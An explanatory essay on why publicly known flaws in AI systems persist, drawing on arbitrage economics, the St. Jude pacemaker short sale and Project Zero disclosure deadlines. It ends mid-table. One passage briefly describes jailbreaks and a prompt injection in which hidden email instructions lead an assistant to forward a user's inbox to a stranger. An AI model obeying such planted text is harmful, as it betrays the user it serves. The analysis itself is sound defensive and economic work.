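# Why publicly known flaws in deployed AI systems persist without incentives to fix them

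## How the limits of arbitrage apply to known flaws

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes leave a flaw in place long after outsiders have publicly described it. A flaw here means any behavior or defect that can cause harm, whether or not an engineer would call it a security bug. Ignorance cannot explain why a known flaw persists, and its persistence looks odd to outsiders, particularly when the repair seems cheap.

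A share can trade at the wrong price for months even when professionals know the price is wrong. Economists' research on the limits of arbitrage attributes this to the costs, risks and shortage of money that face anyone who tries to correct the price. Part of that explanation also applies to AI, where it shifts attention from who knows about an error to who would gain by correcting it and who is able to.

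### Arbitrage and its costs

Arbitrage is trading to profit from a wrong price. In the textbook case, a trader finds the same asset selling at two prices, buys at the lower price, sells at the higher one and keeps the difference, with no capital and no risk. Buying pushes the low price up and selling pushes the high price down, so the trade also corrects the error, an effect on which much of financial economics depends.

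*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) begins with a nearly textbook arbitrage trade. Two futures contracts, one in London and one in Frankfurt, are for delivery of the same German government bonds on the same day. The London contract sells for 240,000 marks and the Frankfurt one for 245,000. An arbitrageur who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt is sure to make 5,000 marks by the delivery date. But the exchanges require deposits totaling 6,500 marks, and if the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000 before it falls back, the Frankfurt exchange requires another 5,000 marks at once. A trader with enough cash can pay and wait, but one without it has to close the position at a loss, despite having judged the prices correctly.

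Real mispricings can be much cruder than this. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010), a survey of the theory, describes the case of Palm, a maker of handheld devices. Its parent company, 3Com, sold a small part of it on the stock market on March 2, 2000, and promised to give the rest to 3Com's shareholders later that year, at 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have been worth at least 1.525 Palm shares, or about $145 at Palm's closing price that day. It closed at $81.81. The two prices implied that the rest of 3Com's business was worth minus $22 billion. Simple arithmetic was enough to see the mistake, but it lasted roughly two months.

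Gromb and Vayanos sort the obstacles to arbitrage into four kinds. First, the trades carry risk. Second, betting against an overpriced asset usually requires selling it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later, and the lender charges for the loan. Third, creditors and exchanges limit how large a position a trader can build with borrowed money. Fourth, outside investors limit how much of their own money they give traders.

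Informed traders can lose money on a mispriced asset even when there is no bad news about it. Noise traders are those whose demand does not follow an asset's real value; they act on a hunch, a broker's tip or a fashion. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) models two assets that pay the same fixed dividend. One is in unlimited supply and always costs 1. The other exists in a fixed quantity, and noise traders misjudge its future price by a random amount in every period. Its price departs from 1 because a rational trader who buys it below 1 must later sell it to whoever is in the market, and noise traders may be even more pessimistic by then. De Long and colleagues call this danger noise trader risk. It keeps informed traders' bets small, so much of the pricing error remains.

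According to De Long and colleagues, the economists Milton Friedman and Eugene Fama argued that noise traders lose money to better-informed rivals and so disappear. De Long and colleagues found that this need not happen. Noise traders who are too optimistic on average hold more of the risky asset than their cautious rivals, and they can earn more as payment for bearing a risk that they themselves create.

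### Specialists who run out of money

Another difficulty, according to Shleifer and Vishny, is that specialists mostly invest other people's money, because few individuals have both the knowledge to spot a mispricing and the capital to trade against it. The people whose money it is do not understand the trades and judge the specialists by their results.

Their model has three dates. Specialists know that an asset is worth V. At date 3 everybody learns this, so a purchase below V is sure to pay in the end. At dates 1 and 2 noise traders are too pessimistic by the amounts S₁ and S₂, and in total they spend only V − S₁ and V − S₂ on the asset. There is one unit of it. Its price is therefore whatever the noise traders spend plus whatever the specialists spend:

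p₁ = V − S₁ + D₁

p₂ = V − S₂ + F₂

D₁ is the sum that specialists invest at date 1 out of their funds, F₁. F₂ is what they have left at date 2, and if the price is still low they invest all of it, since only the certain recovery lies ahead. How much they have left depends on how their bet has gone:

F₂ = F₁ − aD₁(1 − p₂/p₁)

The expression in brackets is the fraction by which the price has fallen. When a equals 1, specialists lose money only from the fall in price. When a is above 1, they lose more because investors react to the loss by withdrawing money.

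Let V = 100, S₁ = 30, S₂ = 40 and a = 1.2, and let the specialists commit everything at the start, so that F₁ = D₁ = 20. (Shleifer and Vishny use the same figures on a scale of 1.) The price at date 1 is 100 − 30 + 20 = 90. Then the pessimism deepens from 30 to 40. Price and funds at date 2 depend on each other, and solving p₂ = 60 + F₂ and F₂ = 20 − 24(1 − p₂/90) together gives a price of about 76.4 and funds of about 16.4. The specialists' funds have fallen by 3.6, of which 3.0 is from the drop in price and 0.6 is from investors withdrawing money. An asset that costs 76.4 and will certainly be worth 100 offers a gain of about 31 percent, against 11 percent for a buyer at date 1. The specialists nonetheless sell, because they held 0.222 of the unit at date 1 and can now afford only 0.214.

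Changing a, and nothing else, brings out how much depends on the investors' nerves.

| Investors' response to losses | Specialists' funds at date 2 | Price at date 2 | Certain gain by date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They replace every loss (a = 0) | 20.0 | 80.0 | 25% |
| They neither replace nor withdraw (a = 1) | 17.1 | 77.1 | 30% |
| They withdraw some money (a = 1.2) | 16.4 | 76.4 | 31% |
| They withdraw a lot (a = 2) | 12.0 | 72.0 | 39% |

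The opportunity improves from row to row as the money to take it runs out. Investors see only a loss, which may come from bad luck or a bad manager, so withdrawing money is reasonable, even though they do it when the opportunity is getting better. Specialists who foresee the withdrawals also hold back from the start. In the example, they commit everything at date 1 only if the chance of deeper pessimism is below about 0.35. At a chance of one half, they keep some cash, and the price at date 1 is 87.4 instead of 90.

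Shleifer and Vishny consider several objections to their model. Investors may be slow to leave, a diversified fund does not lose on everything at once, some funds lock their clients in, and traders with fresh money could step in where others give up. They answer that lock-ins are uncommon because clients fear being stuck with a bad manager, that creditors often want their money back even sooner than investors do, and that outsiders seldom have the experience or reputation to enter a specialized market quickly. They give the example of bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Bargain hunters bought as prices fell, but prices kept falling, and many of the buyers lost most of the money they managed and had to sell. Returns were very high afterward, but too late for many of these funds. Events happened in the order the model predicts, though one anecdote does not test the model.

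Publicity does not quickly end pricing errors. By 1997 economists had written a good deal about "value" shares, which are cheap relative to a company's earnings or assets and had outperformed fashionable "glamour" shares over the years. In any single year, though, a portfolio of value shares had only about a 60 percent chance of beating the S&P 500 index, and a manager with a short track record may not survive a bad year. Shleifer and Vishny concede that their account fits obscure opportunities better than famous ones, but they still think investors act decisively only long after an anomaly has become public.

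### Exploitable errors and inadequate systems

A bond or share trader who can hold on does eventually make money, but in other settings no such trade exists. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) distinguishes exploitable errors, which someone could profit by correcting, from errors that nobody could. Suppose that optimists in a town bid house prices too high. A skeptic can decline to buy but can't sell a particular house short, so the skeptic earns nothing by knowing better and the price stays high. An underpriced house is exploitable, because any of thousands of buyers can buy it. Overpriced houses should therefore be much more common than underpriced ones.

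Yudkowsky calls a system inadequate when some blockage stops the people in it from turning money or effort into something widely wanted at a much better rate than they do now. Such a system can stay inadequate without giving anyone a chance to profit by improving it. In one toy example, researchers compete for citations and funders compete for prestige, so a project that would save many lives but bring in neither will not happen. A public-spirited researcher cannot change this alone, because no funder will pay for the work. Nor can a public-spirited funder, who will not find a qualified researcher to do it. AI flaws often have this structure, since the person who finds a flaw usually cannot repair it.

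The opening example in *Inadequate Equilibria* is the Bank of Japan. Following the economist and blogger Scott Sumner, Yudkowsky argued that the bank created too little money before 2013, which cost the country trillions of dollars in growth. Nobody could get rich by knowing this, because share prices already reflected the bad policy. Trading shares could not change the policy either. Only the bank's governors could do that, and they earned no bonus when the economy grew. In 2013, under new leadership, the bank set out to double the money supply. As confirmation, the book cites real growth of 2.3 percent immediately afterwards, following a period of falling output.

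Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked this against official data. Japan's real output had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0 percent in 2013, and Barnett saw no significant change in the trend. The Bank of Japan did not achieve substantial, lasting inflation before 2022, although its target was 2 percent. Barnett objects to the claim that a layman had spotted a trillion-dollar mistake and that events then proved him right. Barnett does not say that printing more money was wrong, and does not strongly dispute Sumner's economics.

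The book has a partial defense. Growth in Japan's working-age population slowed sharply in those years, so steady output may be a sign that looser money helped. And if the bank never produced the inflation it aimed for, the policy was never fully tested. These points support the direction of Yudkowsky's claim, but not the figure in the trillions. The argument about incentives holds either way, because it does not depend on the size of the mistake. But the episode also shows that critics who reason this way about AI have to establish that a flaw is real and harmful before they explain why it lasts.

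In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky warns against "false cynicism." When it was illegal to sell Omegaven, an intravenous nutrition product that spares infants' livers, across state lines, some parents drove for hours every month to get it from Boston. Their effort is evidence against explaining certain infant deaths in American hospitals by supposing that parents do not much care. Similarly, before concluding that a company ignores a flaw because doing so is profitable, one should look for expensive attempts to fix it.

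### Who bears the loss

Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, describes an earlier version of this puzzle in computer security by comparing fraud at cash machines in several countries. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security, which is evidence that the European banks did not simply lack money for the job, though a comparison of four countries cannot rule out other causes. Anderson expects trouble wherever the party that could protect a system does not suffer when protection fails.

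Economists call this kind of cost an externality because it falls on people other than the person whose decision causes it. In an example Anderson takes from the economist Hal Varian, computer users might pay $100 for software that protects their own machines but would hardly pay $1 to stop an attacker from using those machines against Amazon or Microsoft.

Customers could punish careless companies by buying elsewhere if they could tell which companies were careless. Anderson and Moore (2007), in *Information Security Economics*, explain why they often can't, using the "market for lemons" that George Akerlof described in 1970. A town has 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price. Only bad cars remain on the market, and the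 price falls toward $1,000. Anderson and Moore argue that security products have the same problem, and sometimes a worse one, because even the company that wrote the software does not know how secure it is.

AI systems fit this description fairly well. A customer can tell in a few minutes whether a chatbot writes well, but has no practical way to judge how it will handle an unusual request next year. Like that of noise traders, these customers' demand does not follow the product's real quality, so a company that spends heavily on safety may see no extra sales. Pressure to release early makes the problem worse. Anderson and Moore consider it perfectly rational to ship first and get the product right by version 3 in software markets where an early lead tends to turn into dominance.

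### Two inequalities for AI flaws

The two main parties are the vendor, which supplies the AI system and can change it, and the finder, who is anyone outside the vendor who discovers or documents a flaw. Many of the flaws that finders report are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards should block, such as a request for dangerous instructions presented as a scene in a novel. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's interest. For example, instructions hidden in an email could cause an assistant that was asked to summarize an inbox to forward its contents to a stranger.

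Some vendors run a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reports of flaws that the vendor has declared eligible. Other flaws are out of scope, which means that the vendor's policy does not accept or reward reports of them. Whether a finder bothers depends on a sum like this:

expected reward + reputation > effort + legal risk

In a hypothetical case, documenting a flaw properly takes two weeks of work, worth $6,000. The finder has a one in four chance of a $10,000 bounty, worth $2,500 on average, and would get credit worth perhaps $2,000 to their career. They also face a one in a hundred chance of a $100,000 legal bill, an expected cost of $1,000. The finder would be giving up $7,000 for $4,500, so reporting the flaw isn't worthwhile. A safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith, removes the legal risk, but the work is still worth more than the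 expected gain. If the vendor also pays for half of such reports instead of a quarter, the expected gain rises to $7,000 for $6,000 of work, which makes the report worth writing.

The vendor does a different sum:

vendor's own expected loss > cost of the fix + lost usefulness

Many repairs make a product less useful in some way. For example, a filter strict enough to stop a jailbreak will also block some harmless questions, which paying customers notice.

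Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a flaw will cause $50 million of harm, and the vendor will bear 2 percent of it, or $1 million, through refunds, lawsuits and lost business. The fix costs $3 million and doesn't make the product worse. Fixing the flaw would prevent far more harm than it costs, but the vendor would be spending $3 million to save $1 million, so the flaw stays. The fix saves the vendor money only if the vendor bears more than 6 percent of the harm. If the fix also drove away $2 million worth of business, the threshold would be 10 percent. Courts, regulators and angry customers can raise the vendor's share, and engineers can reduce the cost of the fix.

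An outsider's report leads to a repair only if both inequalities hold. A larger bounty can bring in reports that no one would otherwise submit, but it does little to get a flaw fixed if the vendor already knows about it and prefers to leave it.

The analogy with arbitrage fails here because specialists who buy an underpriced share push its price up themselves, without anyone's permission, whereas a report of a flaw fixes nothing unless the vendor acts on it. In this respect a vendor is more like the Bank of Japan, whose policy outsiders can criticize but not change, than like a stock market. The finder also has no equivalent of date 3 in the arbitrage model, when the asset's true value becomes known and everyone who was right profits.

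A published report can still give a vendor more reason to fix a flaw, because it alerts customers, journalists and attackers and so raises the expected loss from doing nothing. Anderson and Moore cite research by Arora and colleagues in which public disclosure led software vendors to issue fixes sooner. The number of reported vulnerabilities declined over time, but attacks increased at first, so users bore some of the harm from putting pressure on vendors.

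One could also try to build the missing market. Anderson and Moore describe a proposal by the economist Rainer Böhme for paired contracts, one that pays out if nobody finds a vulnerability in a program by a certain date and one that pays out if somebody does. If people traded these contracts, the prices would reflect informed traders' views of the software, and someone who found a vulnerability could earn money without relying on the vendor's goodwill. Trading would correct the contracts' prices, but the software would stay the same until the vendor decided to change it.

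### Flaws that nobody knows how to fix

Some flaws may persist because no one knows how to fix them, whatever the vendor's incentives. In the vendor's inequality, the cost of repair then exceeds any budget. Raising the vendor's share of the harm from 2 percent to 100 percent would not produce a fix, though it might persuade the vendor to withdraw the product. Withdrawal is always possible, but it gives up all of the product's usefulness.

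Ordinary software offers a partial parallel. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each very hard to find. A lone attacker finds one in a year. A defender who does ten thousand times as much testing has, at best, a one in ten chance of finding the same bug in that time. Fixing bugs one by one barely reduces the number left. A single change that removes a whole class of them, such as a new compiler that rules out a common memory error, helps far more, where one exists. Jailbreaks look similar, because a vendor may be able to block a particular wording in an afternoon but leave many paraphrases that still work. Prompt injection may be even harder to fix, because a language model receives its user's instructions and an attacker's text through the same channel.

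Evidence can sometimes show whether a flaw persisted because the vendor had little incentive to fix it or because no remedy was known. If incentives were weak, the vendor should fix the flaw soon after it starts costing them more, without any technical advance in between. If no remedy was known, a vendor under heavy pressure should try to fix the flaw and fail. Both explanations can also be true, since a remedy may be unknown because nobody has paid to look for one. A quick repair is therefore good evidence that incentives were the obstacle, but a long delay is consistent with either explanation.

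The same four questions apply to each case: who could gain by exposing the flaw, who had the power to fix it, whether a remedy was available, and what finally changed. Of everyone in these cases, the closest to a real arbitrageur is a short seller who bet against the shares of St. Jude Medical, a maker of heart devices.

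## St. Jude Medical: a short seller profits from exposing a flaw

St. Jude Medical, a Minnesota company, made pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms with electric shocks. In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters Capital bet that St. Jude's shares would fall, then published a report that attackers could tamper with the devices by radio. MedSec, a small security company, had found the weaknesses and was due part of the profit. The devices did not use AI, but the case is a useful benchmark because the finder could earn money without the vendor's cooperation.

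### How a short sale pays

A short seller sells borrowed shares, buys them back after the price falls, and keeps the difference, less the lender's fee (Fortune, 2016). St. Jude's shares closed at $77.82 on the day of the report, down 4.96 percent from about $81.88. A trader who had sold 1,000 borrowed shares at the earlier price would have received $81,880 and could have replaced them for $77,820, a gain of $4,060 before the fee. If the price had risen to $90, the trader would have lost $8,120, and because a price can keep rising, the possible loss has no limit.

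In Shleifer and Vishny's model, specialists may run out of money before everyone else learns what an asset is worth. A short seller can shorten that wait by publishing a report of the bad news on a day of their choosing.

### MedSec takes its findings to an investor

MedSec spent 18 months studying medical devices, according to HIPAA Journal. SecurityWeek's *Security Firm Discloses Medical Device Flaws as Part of Investment Strategy* reports that the firm compared four manufacturers and judged St. Jude's products by far the most vulnerable. MedSec's main concern was Merlin@home, a home transmitter that sends data from a patient's implant to the doctor. The Muddy Waters report, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)*, described two attacks from a modified transmitter, one that made an implant malfunction and one that drained its battery, both from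 up to about 50 feet away. Used transmitters sold on eBay for $35 or less.

According to the report, St. Jude's main competitors already had a remedy. They encrypted their software and checked which device was sending a command, and some required a doctor to hold a wand close to the patient first. The Department of Homeland Security had looked into the security of St. Jude's devices in 2014, so the company had some warning.

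St. Jude had an email address for reports of security flaws. MedSec instead went to Muddy Waters, which agreed to pay it a licensing fee and a percentage of any profits, The Fiscal Times reported.

On August 25, 2016, Muddy Waters published a report predicting that St. Jude would probably have to recall its heart-rhythm devices and stop selling them for at least two years. Those devices brought in 46 percent of the company's revenue, or roughly $2.5 billion a year. St. Jude's shares fell more than 8 percent within 90 minutes and closed about 5 percent down, according to Star Tribune's *St. Jude stock tumbles as report questions company's cybersecurity* (2016). The company called the allegations "absolutely untrue" but did not answer them point by point.

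Abbott Laboratories had agreed in April to buy St. Jude for $25 billion. The pending sale probably supported the share price, because investors expected Abbott to pay the agreed price unless the deal collapsed.

### The dispute and the repair

Five days after the report, a University of Michigan team challenged part of its evidence. *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (University of Michigan, 2016) describes how the team reproduced the error messages that Muddy Waters had presented as signs of a successful "crash" attack. The same messages appeared when a defibrillator was not properly connected to its leads, the wires that run to the heart. Kevin Fu, who directed the university's center for medical device security, told The Washington Times (2016) that the team was not calling the report false, only inconclusive.

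St. Jude sued Muddy Waters and MedSec on September 7. It accused them of defamation, false advertising, conspiracy and market manipulation, according to MPR News' *St. Jude sues short-seller over heart device allegations* (2016). By then the shares were about 4 percent below their price before the report.

The defendants' lawyers hired a security consultancy, Bishop Fox, which tested a more serious claim than the one Michigan had examined. Cryptography Engineering's *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*, by a paid member of the Bishop Fox team, describes how the team used a modified home transmitter to make a defibrillator deliver shocks from several feet away. Reproducing the attack took less than three hours. The defendants were paying for this work, which is a reason for caution, but the result does not conflict with Michigan's, because an error message can be poor evidence of a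 crash even if the device also accepts dangerous commands.

On January 9, 2017, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, confirmed the transmitter's vulnerabilities, according to *FDA Confirms Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of St. Jude’s Implantable Cardiac Devices, Merlin Transmitter* (Fornell, 2017). A government advisory hosted by the cybersecurity agency CISA credited MedSec with the discovery and said that St. Jude had produced new software to reduce the risk. The advisory also said that an attacker would need high skill, whereas Muddy Waters had warned of "low level hackers."

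Abbott had completed its purchase five days earlier, so St. Jude's shares no longer traded when the confirmation came. A short seller waiting for official proof would have had to close the bet before it arrived.

The pacemakers themselves took longer to repair. On August 29, 2017, a year after the report, Abbott released new firmware, the software embedded in a device, for six models. The update required any device trying to communicate with a pacemaker to provide authorization, according to CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*. The recall covered 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, according to Mezher (2017) in *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*. It involved a clinic visit and an update of about three minutes. Abbott and the FDA advised against removing the devices (American Hospital Association, 2017). There were no known reports of harm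 to patients.

The lawsuit was still active in September 2017, after the first patch, according to Pharma Intelligence's *Despite US FDA Alert, Abbott-Muddy Waters Lawsuit Continues* (2017). Abbott had settled it by the time a second patch, for defibrillators, came out in April 2018.

MedSec and Muddy Waters were right about the flaw but largely wrong about its commercial consequences, as the two-year halt in sales they predicted never happened. The first repair came about four and a half months after publication, with no technical advance in between, which suggests that weak incentives had been the obstacle. It is less clear whether the fall in the share price supplied the missing incentive. The FDA began investigating soon after the report appeared, and a device maker probably worries more about a regulator that can order a recall than about a 4 percent fall in its shares.

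### What MedSec stood to earn

MedSec's pay had two parts:

MedSec's pay = licensing fee + share of profits × (size of bet × fall in price − borrowing costs)

Neither firm published the licensing fee or MedSec's percentage of the profit, and the size of the bet was unclear. Suppose Muddy Waters sold $50 million of borrowed shares and promised MedSec a fifth of the profit. The table leaves out the fee and the cost of borrowing.

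| When Muddy Waters buys back | Fall in price | Total profit | MedSec's fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the low on August 25 | 8% | $4.0 million | $800,000 |
| At the close on August 25 | 5% | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| On September 7 | 4% | $2.0 million | $400,000 |

If MedSec had simply reported its findings to St. Jude, it would have received a call from a company security expert within ten business days, some professional credit and apparently no money. Even a $10,000 bounty would have been only one-fortieth of the smallest sum in the table. MedSec had nearly finished its research before it approached Muddy Waters, so the work cost the same whether it reported the findings to St. Jude or took them to the short seller.

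MedSec still faced legal risk. A legal bill of $500,000 would have wiped out its share of the profit at the closing price, and the lawsuit lasted more than a year. St. Jude's chief executive said openly that the suit was meant to stop others from doing the same. A larger investor can absorb that cost more easily than a security company founded the year before, which gives someone who finds a flaw another reason to want a partner with money.

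### Patients and the case for surprise

Security researchers normally practice coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix or an agreed period. MedSec's critics objected that it had publicized a danger to patients who could do little about it, since they could not easily replace a pacemaker. McCarthy's *St. Jude fires back at Muddy Waters, MedSec* quotes Josh Corman, a member of a federal task force on health care security, who worried that the report could alarm patients and "serve as an advertisement to adversaries." A cardiologist on MedSec's board was telling patients to unplug their home transmitters, which carried its own medical risk because it would have stopped doctors from monitoring them remotely.

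Justine Bone, MedSec's chief executive, replied that St. Jude had known of security problems for three years, had done very little, and would have covered up a private report. She added that patients had a right to know and that the published report left out the details an attacker would need. Withholding those details reduced the danger, but it also made the claims hard for outsiders to check, which is partly why the argument with Michigan arose.

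No one can know whether St. Jude would have stalled, because MedSec went public without telling the company first. MedSec also had an option between a private report with no deadline and a surprise attack on the share price. It could have reported the flaw privately and set a date for publication, as Google's Project Zero team does with software companies.

The trade gave MedSec a reason not to warn St. Jude first. A warning would have let St. Jude prepare a patch, and bad news that comes with a patch is worth less to a short seller. MedSec also had a reason to cause alarm, since it earned more the further the shares fell. Ken Hoyme, a device security expert who found nothing infeasible in the report, told the Star Tribune that its authors had "painted a picture that maximizes their benefit." Once a short seller has bought the shares back, it no longer has a financial interest in whether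 anyone fixes the flaw.

### How far flaws usually move share prices

A fall of 5 percent is unusual for news of this kind. Economists measure such effects with event studies, which compare a share's return around an announcement with the return expected given the wider market's movement. If the market rises by 1 percent and a share that normally moves in step with it rises by only 0.4 percent, economists attribute the missing 0.6 percentage points to the announcement.

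That is also the average Telang and Wattal (2007) found in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*. They collected announcements from newspapers and industry sources, so their sample probably leans toward flaws that journalists found interesting, and the average for all flaws may be smaller. Prices fell further when the vendor was small, the market competitive or the flaw severe. They also fell further when no patch was available at disclosure, which gives a short seller a financial reason not to warn the vendor first.

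Later work makes the trade look even less dependable. *Measuring the Cost of Software Vulnerabilities* (Anwar, Khormali and colleagues, 2020) compared share prices with a neural network's predictions and found that disclosures lowered vendors' share prices in some industries but had no effect in others.

On a $50 million bet, a fall of 0.6 percent earns $300,000 before costs, and a finder who gets a fifth of the profit makes $60,000. That is still more than most bounties pay, but the 0.6 percent is an average, and on any given day movements in the rest of the market can easily outweigh it.

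The best-known attempt to repeat the St. Jude trade failed. On March 13, 2018, CTS Labs, an Israeli security company, announced 13 flaws in AMD's processors after giving the company about a day's notice. CTS Labs stated in a disclaimer that it might have a financial interest in the companies it discussed. Within hours, the short seller Viceroy Research published a report titled *AMD – The Obituary*, arguing that AMD's shares were worth nothing. Viceroy said an anonymous source had sent it the findings. Many security researchers suspected an attempt to manipulate the share price, which ended the day little changed.

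Trail of Bits, an outside firm that CTS Labs had paid to check the flaws, confirmed that they were real, and AMD did the same a week later. But an attacker needed administrator access to a computer before using any of them, and AMD expected to release fixes within weeks. Investors seem to have judged the flaws by what they would cost AMD, and to have concluded that they would cost it little.

### Betting against AI developers

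By December 2026 investors could short most of the large American AI developers. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had traded publicly for years. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, listed its shares in June, and Anthropic followed on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI was still private and had delayed its planned listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Investors who doubted OpenAI could short Microsoft, which owns part of it, but most of Microsoft's value comes from other businesses.

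Three days after Anthropic's listing, Leverage Shares by Themes' *How to Short Anthropic (ANT)* (2026) explained how investors could bet against the company using short sales, put options (contracts that gain value when a share falls) and Leverage Shares' own funds, which rise when Anthropic's shares drop.

The size of the developer is a bigger obstacle. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed at a value of $1.5 trillion. A flaw that cost a company of that size $50 million would reduce its value by about 0.003 percent, or a quarter of a cent on an $83 share. Muddy Waters, by contrast, could argue that nearly half of St. Jude's revenue was at risk. A flaw serious enough to make a developer withdraw its main model might matter that much, but a jailbreak that the developer can block with a new filter would not.

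Large swings in AI shares would also obscure a small effect. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic closed its first day of trading at just over $97, then fell by more than 10 percent on the second day as investors sold shares in AI companies generally. A 10 percent rise would cost an investor with a $50 million short position $5 million, nearly 17 times the gain from an average vulnerability announcement. The investor could offset part of this risk by buying shares in other AI companies, but not the part specific to Anthropic. The noise trader risk described by De Long and colleagues is therefore considerable here.

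In one famous case, a model's mistake seemed to move a very large company's shares. In February 2023 Google advertised Bard, a chatbot it had not yet released to the public, using a sample answer that said the James Webb Space Telescope took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004. Reuters reported the error on February 8, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed almost 8 percent lower, a loss of about $100 billion.

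Investors most likely took Bard's mistake as evidence about Google's competition with Microsoft, since a single wrong sentence about astronomy could not have cost Google anything like that much. Microsoft had presented a new version of Bing with a built-in chatbot the day before the shares fell, and investors were already asking whether Google was falling behind. A Google event in Paris on the day of the fall did little to reassure them. Microsoft's own demonstration also contained errors, but its shares suffered no comparable drop. By mid-May Alphabet's shares were above their earlier price. The astronomers who had pointed out the error on Twitter earned nothing from it.

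No known short report has been based on a language model's misbehavior. Prominent reports on companies in the AI business have alleged accounting problems, including Kerrisdale Capital's 2023 report on the software company C3.ai and Hindenburg Research's 2024 report on the server maker Super Micro Computer. False accounts can change what investors think a whole company is worth, which few individual product flaws can do.

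Short selling is least useful against flaws that everyone already knows about. MedSec's findings were valuable to a short seller because investors had not heard them. Once a jailbreak has circulated for months, the share price presumably reflects whatever investors think it will cost the developer, so a short seller earns nothing by repeating the news. The price also leaves out harm to other people. In the earlier example, a flaw does $50 million of damage and the vendor bears $1 million of it, so even perfectly informed investors would value the vendor at only $1 million less. A short seller could not profit from the other $49 million unless a court, a regulator or departing customers made the vendor pay for it.

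## Google Project Zero: public deadlines for fixing software

Google's Project Zero is a team of security researchers who look for flaws in widely used software, including software made by Google's competitors. The team reports each flaw to the vendor privately and publishes the details after a set number of days. It doesn't ask vendors for money or bet on their shares. The deadline puts pressure on vendors because if they do nothing, the details will become public while their customers are still exposed.

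### From the vendor's timetable to a fixed date

In 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers, the US Defense Department funded a coordination center, now known as CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. People who found flaws reported them to the center, which passed them to vendors and usually kept the details private until a patch was ready. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from October 9 of that year it would publish each flaw 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. It could change the date if, for example, attackers were already using the flaw.

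Some critics thought 45 days was too long. Government Technology quoted Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, as objecting that "the bad guys don't need 45 days." He also thought CERT/CC could never satisfy both those who wanted early publication and those who feared it.

According to Project Zero (2019), Google's researchers had let vendors choose when to make flaws public for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. When Google set up Project Zero in 2014, it gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before the team made it public.

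The team has adjusted the rule several times since. In early 2015, after publishing unpatched flaws in Apple and Microsoft products, it gave 14 extra days to vendors that had already scheduled a patch (MacRumors, *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy*, 2015). In 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days even when a patch arrived early (ITPro, *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*). In 2021 it began withholding technical details for another 30 days when vendors patched in time, so that users could install the patch (Willis, 2021). Since July 2025 it has also named the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) explained that a patch passed from one company to another doesn't protect users until it reaches their devices.

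*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced most of Project Zero's earlier rules with a single one. From November 13, 2026, the team publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not the vendor has fixed them. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. According to Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, flaws that attackers are already using get only seven days, and the team has granted five exceptions in 12 years.

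Three days after Silvanovich's announcement, Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for flaws it finds in other people's software (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). In 2027, the limit falls from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026) reported in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that AI has made it more likely that someone else will soon find the same flaw.

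### Why a vendor left alone patches late

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modeled the decision that a deadline is meant to influence. A vendor chooses when to release a patch, and a public body such as CERT/CC chooses how long to keep the flaw secret. Working faster costs the vendor more, while delay gives attackers more time to find the flaw and harm users. The vendor and the public body add up these costs differently:

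vendor's cost = cost of the patch + vendor's share of the losses

total cost = cost of the patch + all of the losses

Because the vendor counts only part of the losses, it typically patches later than would be best for everyone.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a deadline changes the vendor's choice. Suppose a patch costs $36 million divided by the number of days the vendor takes to write it, so a 90-day patch costs $400,000 and a 60-day patch costs $600,000. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who discover it on their own do $10,000 of damage a day. After publication, the damage rises to $100,000 a day until the patch arrives. The vendor bears a tenth of the damage throughout.

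At day 90, one more day of delay saves the vendor about $4,400 in development costs. If the flaw is still secret, that day costs the vendor only $1,000 in damage, so it delays the patch until about day 190. If the flaw becomes public on day 90, each further day costs the vendor $10,000, so it has the patch ready by day 90.

| Publication deadline | Patch released | Cost of patch | Damage from attacks | Total |
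|---|---|---|---|---|
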